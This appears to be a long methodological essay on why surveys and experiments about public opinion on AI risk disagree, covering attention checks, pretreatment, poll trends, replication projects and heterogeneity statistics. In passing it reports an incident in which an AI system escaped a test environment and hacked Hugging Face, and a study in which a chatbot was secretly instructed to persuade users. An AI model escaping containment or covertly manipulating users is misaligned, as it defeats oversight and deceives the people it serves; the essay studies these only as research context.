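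A message's strength may depend on its vividness as well as its length. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about statistics did, apparently because people found the victim stories more vivid.

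### Attention and manipulation checks

If a message changes only the people who take it in, then:

measured effect = share who take it in × effect on those people

Suppose a message raises the share of people who are worried by 12 points among those who read it properly. Two teams each test it on 1,000 people from the same population, split evenly into a message group and a control group, so the margin of error for the difference is about 6.2 points. In the first team's message group, everyone reads the message properly, and the team finds an effect of about 12 points. In the second team's message group, half the people skip it, so the expected effect is 6 points and the team will report "no significant effect" about half the time.

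A manipulation check is a question that tests whether people understood a message or reacted to it as intended. The Oxford student asked people which emotions they had felt while reading, because an article meant to cause fear can't be used to test the effects of fear if it frightens nobody. Hou and colleagues gave a comprehension test after each article and kept only people who answered at least seven of nine questions correctly, which cut the sample from 900 to 815.

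Dropping people who fail a check removes the dilution, but it can also make the groups less alike. Of those who read about language models, 88% passed after the human-like version and 81% after the neutral one. If the neutral text was harder to follow, the people left in that group would be slightly better readers than those left in the other group, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison. The problem is probably small here because the two versions produced similar results. Researchers can avoid this problem by screening out inattentive people before anyone sees a message, then reporting the effect on everyone who remains.

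### Pretreatment

Some participants have already taken in the message before the experiment starts. Political scientists call this pretreatment, and James Druckman and Thomas Leeper argued in 2012 that it can make an influential message appear to have no effect.

Suppose a warning raises the share of people who are worried from 40% to 50% when they hear it for the first time, and the effect lasts. If half the public has already heard it on the news, 45% of the control group will be worried. Everyone in the message group will have heard it, so 50% of them will be worried. The experiment will find an effect of 5 points, although the effect on people hearing the warning for the first time is 10 points. If everyone had already heard it on the news, the experiment would find no effect.

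Pretreatment (earlier exposure to the warning) and inattention together shrink the measured effect further than either does alone. If only 60% of the people who are new to the warning read it properly, a 5-point effect shrinks to 3 points. A 3-point margin of error for the difference between two groups requires about 2,100 people in each, more than most of these experiments had.

The closest evidence on AI risk comes from the Harvard event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the self-described experts did. Pretreatment would explain this, but experts may also have firmer opinions for other reasons. Similarly, Travis M. notes that the extra descriptions may have had little effect either because people's views were already stable or because people were already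 so worried that their concern had little room to rise.

Despite AI's publicity in 2026, the evidence suggests that some people still have not heard the warnings. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The first round's script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second round's script described how OpenAI's AI had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that most participants had never heard of the incident.

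Engagious did not assign the scripts at random and changed other parts between rounds, so we can't tell whether the incident alone made the difference. But if most participants hadn't heard of a widely reported event only weeks after it happened, there are still many people to inform. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views and sponsored a science video that drew 1.8 million. Its chief executive still spoke of a "massive awareness gap" with the public. If each of the 1.8 million views came from a different American adult, the science video would have reached about 0.7% of American adults.

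People are much more likely to have heard of the general idea of dangerous AI than of a particular recent event. Participants in the second round of focus groups brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, though the script had mentioned Hollywood. People may therefore learn little from a message that only raises the possibility of machines turning on them, but a lot from one about a recent event they haven't heard about. Experiments run in the same year could get different results just because they used different kinds of message.

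### One open chat and eight weeks of covert persuasion

In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to read the message, but outside surveys, people can ignore it or never see it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They studied universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, not AI risk.

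Researchers recruited registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

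The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034. When the researchers reduced one question to whether people supported a monthly payment of $1,500, the conversation shifted support by 21 points and the covert persuasion by 1 point.

Dilution explains only part of this tenfold gap. In the covert group, 60% of people had at least one conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform because too few people were raising the subject. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap probably reflects weaker exposure, since the chatbot mentioned the subject in passing, in an average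 of two or three conversations per person over eight weeks.

Timing may also have contributed, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended. In a separate test on the same platform, people paid to discuss social media with a chatbot favourable to it became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the effect had faded by about 40%, to 0.101.

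The factor of ten doesn't apply to messages about AI risk, because a campaign on AI risk usually makes its case openly, which is more like the open conversation than the covert one. But a campaign still has to reach people. If the video with 1.8 million views had raised worry by 10 points among everyone who watched it, the share of American adults who are worried would have risen by less than 0.1 points, which no poll could detect. A message can therefore work well in a survey experiment without measurably changing national opinion, and the two results are consistent.

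### Which disagreements are real

Differences in design explain most of the apparent disagreements between these experiments. Extinction messages rank last among slogans, yet they make catastrophe seem more possible to readers. Fearful messages raise perceived risk more than hopeful ones do, but tone hardly affects support for regulation. Hou and colleagues found that human-like language made little difference, while their Doomsday packet had a large effect. These results are compatible because the first comparison changed the style and the second changed the content.

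Hoes and Gilardi's own experiments still conflict with each other. In their second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10, as the distraction argument predicts. In the third, three weeks later, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11. Judging by the reported significance levels, the 0.53-point gap is at least two and a half times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Two changes between the experiments could matter. The second included British respondents and asked each person to rate one statement of each kind, while the third included only Americans and asked everyone to rate all the statements.

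The conflict could also come from testing so many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and if none were true, about three would still look significant at the usual threshold. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point drop fell just short of significance. The third experiment was larger, and it rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. That makes serious distraction unlikely, at least right after people read five headlines, but the paper's title is firmer than its mixed results justify.

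The effect of counterarguments is less settled. In AI Impacts' polls, they seem to have turned a small rise into a fall. When Bingaman and colleagues showed people both the hopeful and the frightening sentence, opinion ended up close to the control group's. In the University of Maryland's survey, large majorities still supported AI regulation after reading arguments against it. These results may be compatible, since people can become less sure that AI will destroy humanity and still want it tested before release. But the surveys measured different things, and only Bingaman and colleagues assigned the opposing message at random.

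It is also unclear whether detail makes warnings more effective. Longer descriptions barely raised concern in Travis M.'s experiment, while short stories raised it every time in the experiment on vividness. The vividness experiment had no control group that read something unrelated, so some of the rise may come from asking people about AI risk twice. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning people to read a bare definition, a longer description, a story or an unrelated text, and asking everyone the same questions. Testing many messages of each kind at once, as megastudies do, would also show whether the results depend on a particular story.

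## The case that AI polls mostly agree

An alternative to the explanations so far is that AI polls mostly agree, and that readers mistake differences in degree for differences in direction. A poll with a middle answer will show less enthusiasm than one without, but both may show more people with negative than positive views. On this view, many of the remaining gaps arise because pollsters asked at different times and opinion changed in between.

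### Five surveys that lean the same way

In November 2026, Roser compared five recent American surveys for Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems. He included only surveys that recruited people at random and published their full wording and results. Quinnipiac polled by telephone, and the other four used probability panels. Those four include Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, and the October poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), whose AI findings appear in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

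| Survey | Dates in 2026 and sample | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 85% |
| Gallup | May 4–11; 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 81% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the United States over ten years | 39% | 18% | 68% |
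| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | 62% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 58% |

Chance can't explain why all five lean the same way. Even the smallest lead, 15 points in the October poll, is nearly four times that poll's margin of error for a lead, about 4 points. The surveys also used different questions, and one was by telephone while the others were mainly online, so a quirk in one question or method could not have produced the lean in all five. An error they all share could have, such as one caused by relying on the minority of people who are willing to answer surveys.

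People also lean negative when pollsters ask about AI in other ways. Pew Research Center (2025) had people rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately, and 57% called the risks high or very high, compared with 25% for the benefits. In two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, including education, the economy and children's safety online. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every area except medical research.

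The five surveys differ on how strongly people lean negative. Among people who took a side, the negative share ranges from 58% to 85%, and it is higher in the three surveys that offered a middle answer. This suggests that mild optimists are more likely than mild pessimists to choose the middle when they can. Without its middle answer, Pew's "more concerned" share would therefore probably fall short of 84%, which is what it would be if people in the middle split like everyone else. In the other two surveys, which gave people only two sides to choose from, 55% and 57% chose the negative one.

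Roser's title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, is too strong, because one of his own five surveys contains a counterexample. ABC News reports that when the October poll asked whether AI is good or bad for people personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a Fox News poll, where 50% of registered voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society.

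Two polls taken less than a month apart in summer 2025 are the strongest counterexample. YouGov (2025) found that 47% of adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 26% expected them to be positive. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether "programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America, and 48% said good and 28% said bad. The net positive share was 41 points higher in the Napolitan poll, which is too large a gap to be explained by the difference between voters and adult citizens. The mention of ChatGPT probably made people think of a tool they found useful. But the two firms also recruit differently, and nobody has tested the two wordings on one sample.

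Americans therefore lean negative when a question is about society or AI in general, but are more evenly divided when it is about their own lives or particular products. The comparison does not cover other countries, many of which are more positive about AI.

### YouGov's tests in April 2023

Critics of a poll often blame its wording or question order, but few pollsters respond by rerunning the poll with those features changed. YouGov did so in 2023. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very, 27% somewhat). Two questions came before this one. The first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the second asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics in the media and on social media objected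 that these earlier questions could frighten people.

From April 7 to 11, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens the same question, with very different questions around it. It dropped the one about machine intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. It began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction. The 10% of people who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity were not asked how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

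This is good evidence that the first result did not depend on its lead-in. The simple formula gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference between the two polls, so the changes together probably moved concern by no more than that. But YouGov made all the changes at once, so the test measures only their net effect. Removing the phrase about profound risks may have lowered concern, while starting with the end of humanity may have raised it by about as much.

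Other results from the same poll suggest that answers depend heavily on how a question presents the danger. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity ought to be worried that humanity will end, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. YouGov attributes the gap to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause seems to have made the danger easier to picture.

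A percentage can be stable without being meaningful. In the same poll, a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed. Some of the 46% may therefore be people who would express mild concern about anything on a list.

### What the wording test could detect

The second poll also contained a split-ballot experiment, in which YouGov randomly gave each person one of three questions about pausing AI development.

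| Version | Lead-in | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 57% | 22% |
| Original | More than 1,000 technology leaders have called for a pause, citing "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| Balanced | The original lead-in, plus critics who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits | 60% | 20% |

All three ended by asking whether people would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. Someone who thinks polls mostly agree could add that support hardly changed even in the balanced version, which should have been the hardest test because it gave people a reason to oppose the pause.

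However, with 1,000 people divided among three versions, each had only about 333 respondents. The margin of error for the difference between the original and simple versions is:

1.96 × √( 0.61 × 0.39 / 333 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 333 ) = 0.075, or about 7.5 points

The observed gap of 4 points is well within that margin. It is compatible with the original lead-in having no effect or raising support by 11 points. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 10 points about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people for each version. Its first poll had 20,810 people, and if YouGov had divided them among the three versions, it could have detected gaps of less than 2 points.

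Comparing the two polls shows a clearer difference. YouGov (2023) used the original wording and found 69% in favour of a pause and 13% opposed. About a week later, it used the same wording and found 61% in favour and 19% opposed. The margin of error for this comparison is about 5.3 points, nearly all of it from the smaller group, so the 8-point drop in support is unlikely to be chance. Weighting widens the margin, but it would have to more than double the variance for the drop to fall within it.

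Something other than the wording must have changed. The first poll took place shortly after the technology leaders published their letter, so support may have fallen as news coverage died down. The order of the questions was also different, though people who had just considered nine ways for humanity to end might be expected to favour a pause more, not less. The two samples also came from slightly different populations, adults and adult citizens. YouGov's data can't separate these possible causes, but the gap between two polls with identical wording was twice the widest gap between versions of the question.

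This result suggests that people sometimes make too much of a question's lead-in, which supports the case that AI polls mostly agree. But if two polls by one firm can differ by 8 points with the same question, there is little reason to expect polls by different firms to match. The experiment also varied only the lead-in, and the answer options account for some of the largest gaps between polls.

### Changes of opinion over time

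Two accurate polls will disagree if the public changes its mind between them. Pollsters measure such changes by asking the same question repeatedly. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who are more concerned has risen from 37% to 52%, and the share who are more excited has fallen from 18% to 9%.

Pew changed the question's wording after 2021. That year, it included its definition of AI in the question and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". From December 2022, it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" instead. Pew kept the same answer options and reports the results as one trend. In its 2025 survey, it put the definition in the preceding question, on how much people had heard about AI.

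The "more concerned" share moved only from 37% to 38% when Pew introduced the new wording, so the wording probably didn't make people more worried. The share then rose to 52% by August 2023, while the wording stayed the same. The new wording could have hidden a real change in the first year, but only if the two were about equal and in opposite directions. Starting the trend in December 2022 avoids this problem, and the rise is then 14 points instead of 15.

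Pew's average "more concerned" share has barely moved since 2023 because opposite shifts among age groups largely cancelled out. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

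Other organisations have also repeated their questions. YouGov (2023) asked its extinction question again in November 2023. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports the result from the end of 2024, and YouGov reports two more from 2025.

| Organisation | Answer tracked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
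| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| Napolitan News Service | AI programs like ChatGPT are bad for America | 34% (June 2023), 28% (July 2025), 40% (December 2025) |
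| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

Opinion can evidently move by 10 points or more within a year. YouGov asked the same question in April 2023 and late 2024, and its figure fell from 46% to 36%, probably because the public had become less worried rather than because either poll was flawed. Concern then rose again in 2025. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly in 2023, after six years of tracking.

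The trackers don't agree on the timing, however. Between 2023 and 2025, Gallup's figure fell by 9 points while Pew's fell by 2, which could be noise. The two may differ because Pew asks which feeling is stronger, and people can judge AI less harmful without feeling less uneasy about it. In mid-2025, Napolitan News Service recorded its lowest figure just as YouGov's figure for harm to society reached its highest. People may have been warming to chatbots while growing more worried about AI's wider effects, but a difference between the firms could also explain this.

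Change over time can't explain the largest conflict between polls either. Pew's figures suggest that concern was rising between Monmouth University's poll in early 2023 and Rethink Priorities' poll, which could account for some of the 15-point gap in support for an FDA-style agency. But Rethink Priorities also found far more people expecting good from AI than Monmouth had, and growing concern should have reduced that number.

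### What agreement on direction leaves open

Most Americans lean negative on AI, but that does not show how large they think any particular danger is. Roser writes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, citing the 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll who were concerned about it. That is fair if any chance above zero counts as a risk. But ABC News reports that when the October poll asked people to rate the risks, 33% rated human extinction a high risk, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs.

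The negative lean also doesn't show how much the issue matters to people, since few voters in Jain's report named AI as a top issue. In the October poll, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos asked which party people trusted more on 13 subjects. On AI, 49% trusted neither, the highest share for any subject. Widespread unease about AI has not yet given either party a clear advantage.

General attitudes are an even weaker guide to support for particular policies. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to local data centres rose sharply in 2026 while expectations of AI's overall impact barely changed. Most of the panel also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but they agreed less about who should act. When asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

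Polls that lean the same way can also disagree about who is worried. In 2023, Pew found that 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of those over 65. A few months earlier, YouGov had found that 60% of young people were concerned about AI ending humanity, but only 30% of older people were. The results for people who use AI reverse in a similar way. In YouGov's poll, 63% of regular users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. These last two surveys are three years apart, and people who use AI now may differ from those who did in 2023. Even so, a campaign that chose its audience from a general question about AI could easily miss the people most worried about extinction.

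## What multi-site replication shows about the causes

Differences between samples, differences between questions or scenarios, and chance could each make surveys about AI risk disagree. It is hard to tell from AI surveys how much each cause contributes, because two of them usually differ in wording, sample and date at once. Psychologists and political scientists have separated the causes on other subjects with two kinds of large project. In a multi-site replication, many teams run one study with a common protocol, so the people vary but the materials don't. In a many-design project, researchers randomly assign people from one pool to different studies of the same question, so only the materials vary.

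### Measuring variation beyond chance

Results would differ from site to site even if the true effect were the same everywhere, so researchers first estimate how much variation chance would produce. Suppose four sites test the same warning about AI, and it raises the share of people who are worried by 2, 5, 8 and 11 percentage points. With roughly 2,500 people per site, each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, meaning that chance typically puts it about 2 points from the true effect.

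The average effect is 6.5 points. The variance of the four results is the sum of their squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of sites:

(4.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 4.5²) / 3 = 15

Chance alone would produce a variance of 2², or 4. The remaining 11 is the between-study variance, τ², which measures how much the true effect differs between sites. Its square root, τ, is the between-site standard deviation, about 3.3 points.

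I-squared is the share of the total variance that chance does not explain:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 11 / (11 + 4) = 73%

I-squared is the proportion of the variation in measured effects that comes from true differences between sites rather than sampling error. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that effects vary a lot, though people often read it that way. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 3.3 points across sites. With 10,000 people per site, the standard error at each site (σ) would be 1 point and I-squared would be 92%. With about 625 people per site, I-squared would be 41%, even though the true effects vary by the same amount in both cases.

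A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect at a new, similar site would probably fall. It differs from a confidence interval, which shows only where the average probably lies. The formula is:

prediction interval = average ± t × √( τ² + SE² )

SE, the standard error of the average, is √(15 / 4), or 1.9 points, so the square root in the formula is 3.8. If many sites had produced these figures, t would be about 2 and the interval would run from about −1 to 14 points. With only four sites, the estimate of τ is unreliable, so t rises to 4.3 and the interval runs from −10 to 23 points. The warning probably works on average, but with only four results, we can't rule out that it would backfire at a fifth site.

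### The same study in many samples

Richard Klein and colleagues organised the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, in which teams repeated 13 psychological findings in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Ten findings were replicated, including three of the effects that make AI polls hard to compare: Rugg's difference between answers to "forbid" and "not allow" questions, Hyman and Sheatsley's question-order effect with Communist reporters, and the effect of answer ranges on how much television people say they watch. Whether a finding replicated depended much more on the finding than on the sample.

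*Many Labs 2*, the second and larger project, tested 28 findings on a total of 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. There were 125 samples, and each finding was tested in about half of them. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Findings that failed overall mostly failed everywhere, so differences between samples could rarely explain why the original studies had found an effect and the new ones had not.

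Results varied modestly between samples. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017) cites a reanalysis of one set of close replications that found some heterogeneity in nine of 14 real effects. The average I-squared for those nine was 21%, compared with a median of 71% in 705 published meta-analyses, which combine studies that differ in materials as well as people.

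Estimates of how much an effect varies across close replications may be too low or too high. When few labs take part, the usual methods tend to miss small differences and often return exactly zero. If the true effect is the same in every lab, chance can only push the estimate up, because analysts round negative variance estimates to zero. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, warn that this upward bias could be substantial in their pooled data, which include four Many Labs projects.

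Neither Many Labs project compared national samples with cheap online ones, the comparison that matters most for AI surveys. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, made that comparison using 27 survey experiments that researchers ran on national samples, mostly from a probability panel, and then repeated on Mechanical Turk, an opt-in platform. They divided respondents by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, and compared each group's treatment effects across the two samples.

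The two effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions. The choice of sample therefore changed the size of some effects but hardly ever reversed them. The paper reports 101,745 responses. According to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* (2026), that figure counts many people more than once and the analyses rest on 69,599 observations, but no conclusion changes.

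Coppock and colleagues considered two reasons why the national and Mechanical Turk samples might agree. Either the experiments affected nearly everyone alike, or people's responses differed in ways unrelated to joining Mechanical Turk. If responses differed, the groups that responded most in the national sample should also have responded most on Mechanical Turk. Mostly they did not, and the effects in all groups clustered around the average, so Coppock and colleagues concluded that people respond alike. But the groups were small, so noise could have hidden a real pattern. *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, replies that all treatment effects vary and that the useful question is how much.

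This result may not hold for AI, for two reasons. Coppock and colleagues collected their data before chatbots, and Mechanical Turk has since become the platform with the most AI-generated answers. Warnings about AI may also affect groups less evenly than the messages in their 27 experiments did, because some people already follow the subject closely. At the Harvard event, none of the self-described experts raised their estimates of the risk.

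### Different designs for one hypothesis

The variation in results is very different when the people stay the same and the materials change. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy and colleagues had 15 research teams independently design studies to answer the same five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious associations. They then randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to the different versions.

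For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, effects ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points, so that range corresponds to a drop of about 18 points in one team's study and a rise of 13 in another's. Landy and colleagues found that teams' skill at designing studies explained almost none of the variation. But other scientists could partly predict the results from the materials, so the variation was not just noise.

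Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, applied the same idea to one question, whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly picked 50 of 95 submitted designs, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment with a competitive condition and a control condition. In January 2022, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 18,123 people from Prolific to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

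On average, competition reduced moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations, equivalent to about 4 points on an evenly split question. Seven designs showed a significant reduction, two showed a significant increase, and 36 showed neither. Chance explained about a quarter of the variance in these results (I-squared was 73%). The true effects varied across designs with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.169, or about 8 points. The resulting prediction interval for a new design's true effect runs from roughly −0.43 to +0.26. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three designs in ten would find that competition improves behaviour, however large their samples.

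Each team rated the quality of ten other designs, and the ratings did not predict the size or direction of the effects. But the evidence of heterogeneity was weaker among the better-rated half of the designs, so careful design may reduce the disagreement somewhat.

The 45 teams did not all measure the same thing. Twenty-three measured cheating or deception, nine donations to charity, nine generosity to other participants, and four something else. Some of the variation that Huber and colleagues attribute to design therefore comes from differences in what the teams measured, and is weak evidence about the effect of slightly rewording a poll question. But the comparison is fair for experiments on AI risk messages, since some of those measure how capable AI seems of causing catastrophe and others measure support for a pause.

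### Comparing samples, designs and analysis

Holzmeister and colleagues put these projects on a common scale. Besides samples and designs, they looked at a third source of variation, the choices analysts make when they process the same data. They measured each source with a heterogeneity factor, H, the number by which researchers must multiply a study's standard error to allow for real differences between studies:

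H = √( (σ² + τ²) / σ² )

In the invented example with four sites, H is √(15 / 4), or 1.9. A value of 1 means that chance explains everything.

| What varied | Evidence | Median H | Range of H | Median τ, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 estimates from 13 papers | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 | 0.06 |
| Design | 11 estimates from 2 papers | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5 estimates from 3 papers | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 | Not comparable |

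Like I-squared, H rises with sample size, so studies with more people per version have a higher H for the same real variation. Comparing τ avoids this problem. The typical difference between designs (τ = 0.23) was about four times the typical difference between samples (τ = 0.06), or about 11 points compared with 3 on an evenly split question. If a set of experiments varied in both ways by these amounts, the design would account for about 94% of the real variation and the sample for about 6%, since variances add (0.06² out of 0.06² + 0.23²).

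That split probably understates the role of samples. The Many Labs participants were typically students from Western countries, who resemble one another more than Americans resemble Nigerians. Many of the effects were also close to zero, which left little room for them to vary between samples. The design figure rests on only two papers, one by Landy and colleagues and one by Huber and colleagues. Holzmeister and colleagues urge caution for all these reasons, but note that even the smallest design estimate, 1.92, was far above the typical estimate for samples.

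Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true before a well-powered study finds a significant effect. The result raises that chance to 88.5% if H is 1, but if H is 2, the chance that the hypothesis is true across designs in general rises only to 49.2%. A striking result from one AI scenario may therefore be sound for that scenario but have only about an even chance of holding for autonomous AI in general.

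The figures for analysis are the weakest of the three. Removing two outliers from the study with the highest H cut its H from 12.69 to 2.72. The analysts also all worked on the same data, so their errors were related. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) explains that standard methods assume independent studies. Better evidence comes from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, a 2026 project in which 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. The new effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 44% of reanalyses of experiments and 28% of reanalyses of observational studies.

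Analysis probably matters less in AI survey experiments than in most of these studies, since comparing two random groups leaves few choices. Huber and colleagues' data also suggest this, as the variation (τ) fell only from 0.185 with each team's own analysis to 0.169 with a single analysis for everyone. Analysts have more influence on ordinary polls, where they decide which traits to weight on and whom to exclude.

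### Chance and selective publication

Chance distorts published findings more when researchers publish only significant results. Suppose a warning really raises worry by 4 points, and many teams test it on 1,000 people each. An estimate must be at least 6.2 points to be significant, so every significant estimate will be too high, and their average will be about 8 points, twice the real effect. If one team publishes a significant estimate and another repeats the study and finds 4 points, readers may look for a difference in wording or sample when there isn't one.

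Large replication projects find shrinkage of this kind. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was expected, because the project repeated only positive results. Roughly half of the findings held up, though the share ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 ways of judging success.

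This mechanism affects experiments more than polls. A pollster who finds that 52% of people are concerned will usually publish the figure whether or not it differs significantly from last year's, although a campaign group may keep an unhelpful result private.

### Testing many messages

This much variation between designs is the main reason to use stimulus sampling, which means testing many messages or scenarios of the same kind. *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* (Clifford, Leeper and Rainey, 2024) applies the idea to party cues, which tell people which party supports a policy. Researchers draw a sample of policies, run the same experiment on each, and combine the results in a model that estimates the average effect and how much it varies between policies.

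Spreading people over more examples usually does more good than recruiting more people. With m scenarios, the standard error of the average effect is:

SE = √( τ² / m + σ² )

Here σ is the chance error for the whole sample. Suppose τ is 8 points, as in Huber and colleagues' project, and a team has 4,000 respondents, so that σ is 1.6 points. With one scenario, the standard error is 8.2 points. Doubling the sample would reduce it only to 8.1. Dividing the same 4,000 people among 20 scenarios would reduce it to 2.4, even though each scenario would have only 200 readers.

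A larger sample can make results from a single scenario more misleading, because it narrows the confidence interval without making the scenario more typical. If the four sites in the invented example were scenarios instead, the 95% confidence interval from one chosen at random would contain the average effect only about 69% of the time. With four times as many participants, the interval would be half as wide and would contain the average only about 43% of the time.

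Persuasion research shows how much results can vary between messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed meta-analyses of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 people. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or about 10 percentage points on an evenly split question. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that worked better on average could do worse in the next study.

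Five of the 30 choices resemble those in experiments on AI risk messages.

| Choice | Average advantage, as a correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid instead of dull | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong threat instead of weak | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Story instead of other formats | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Identifiable victim instead of none | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
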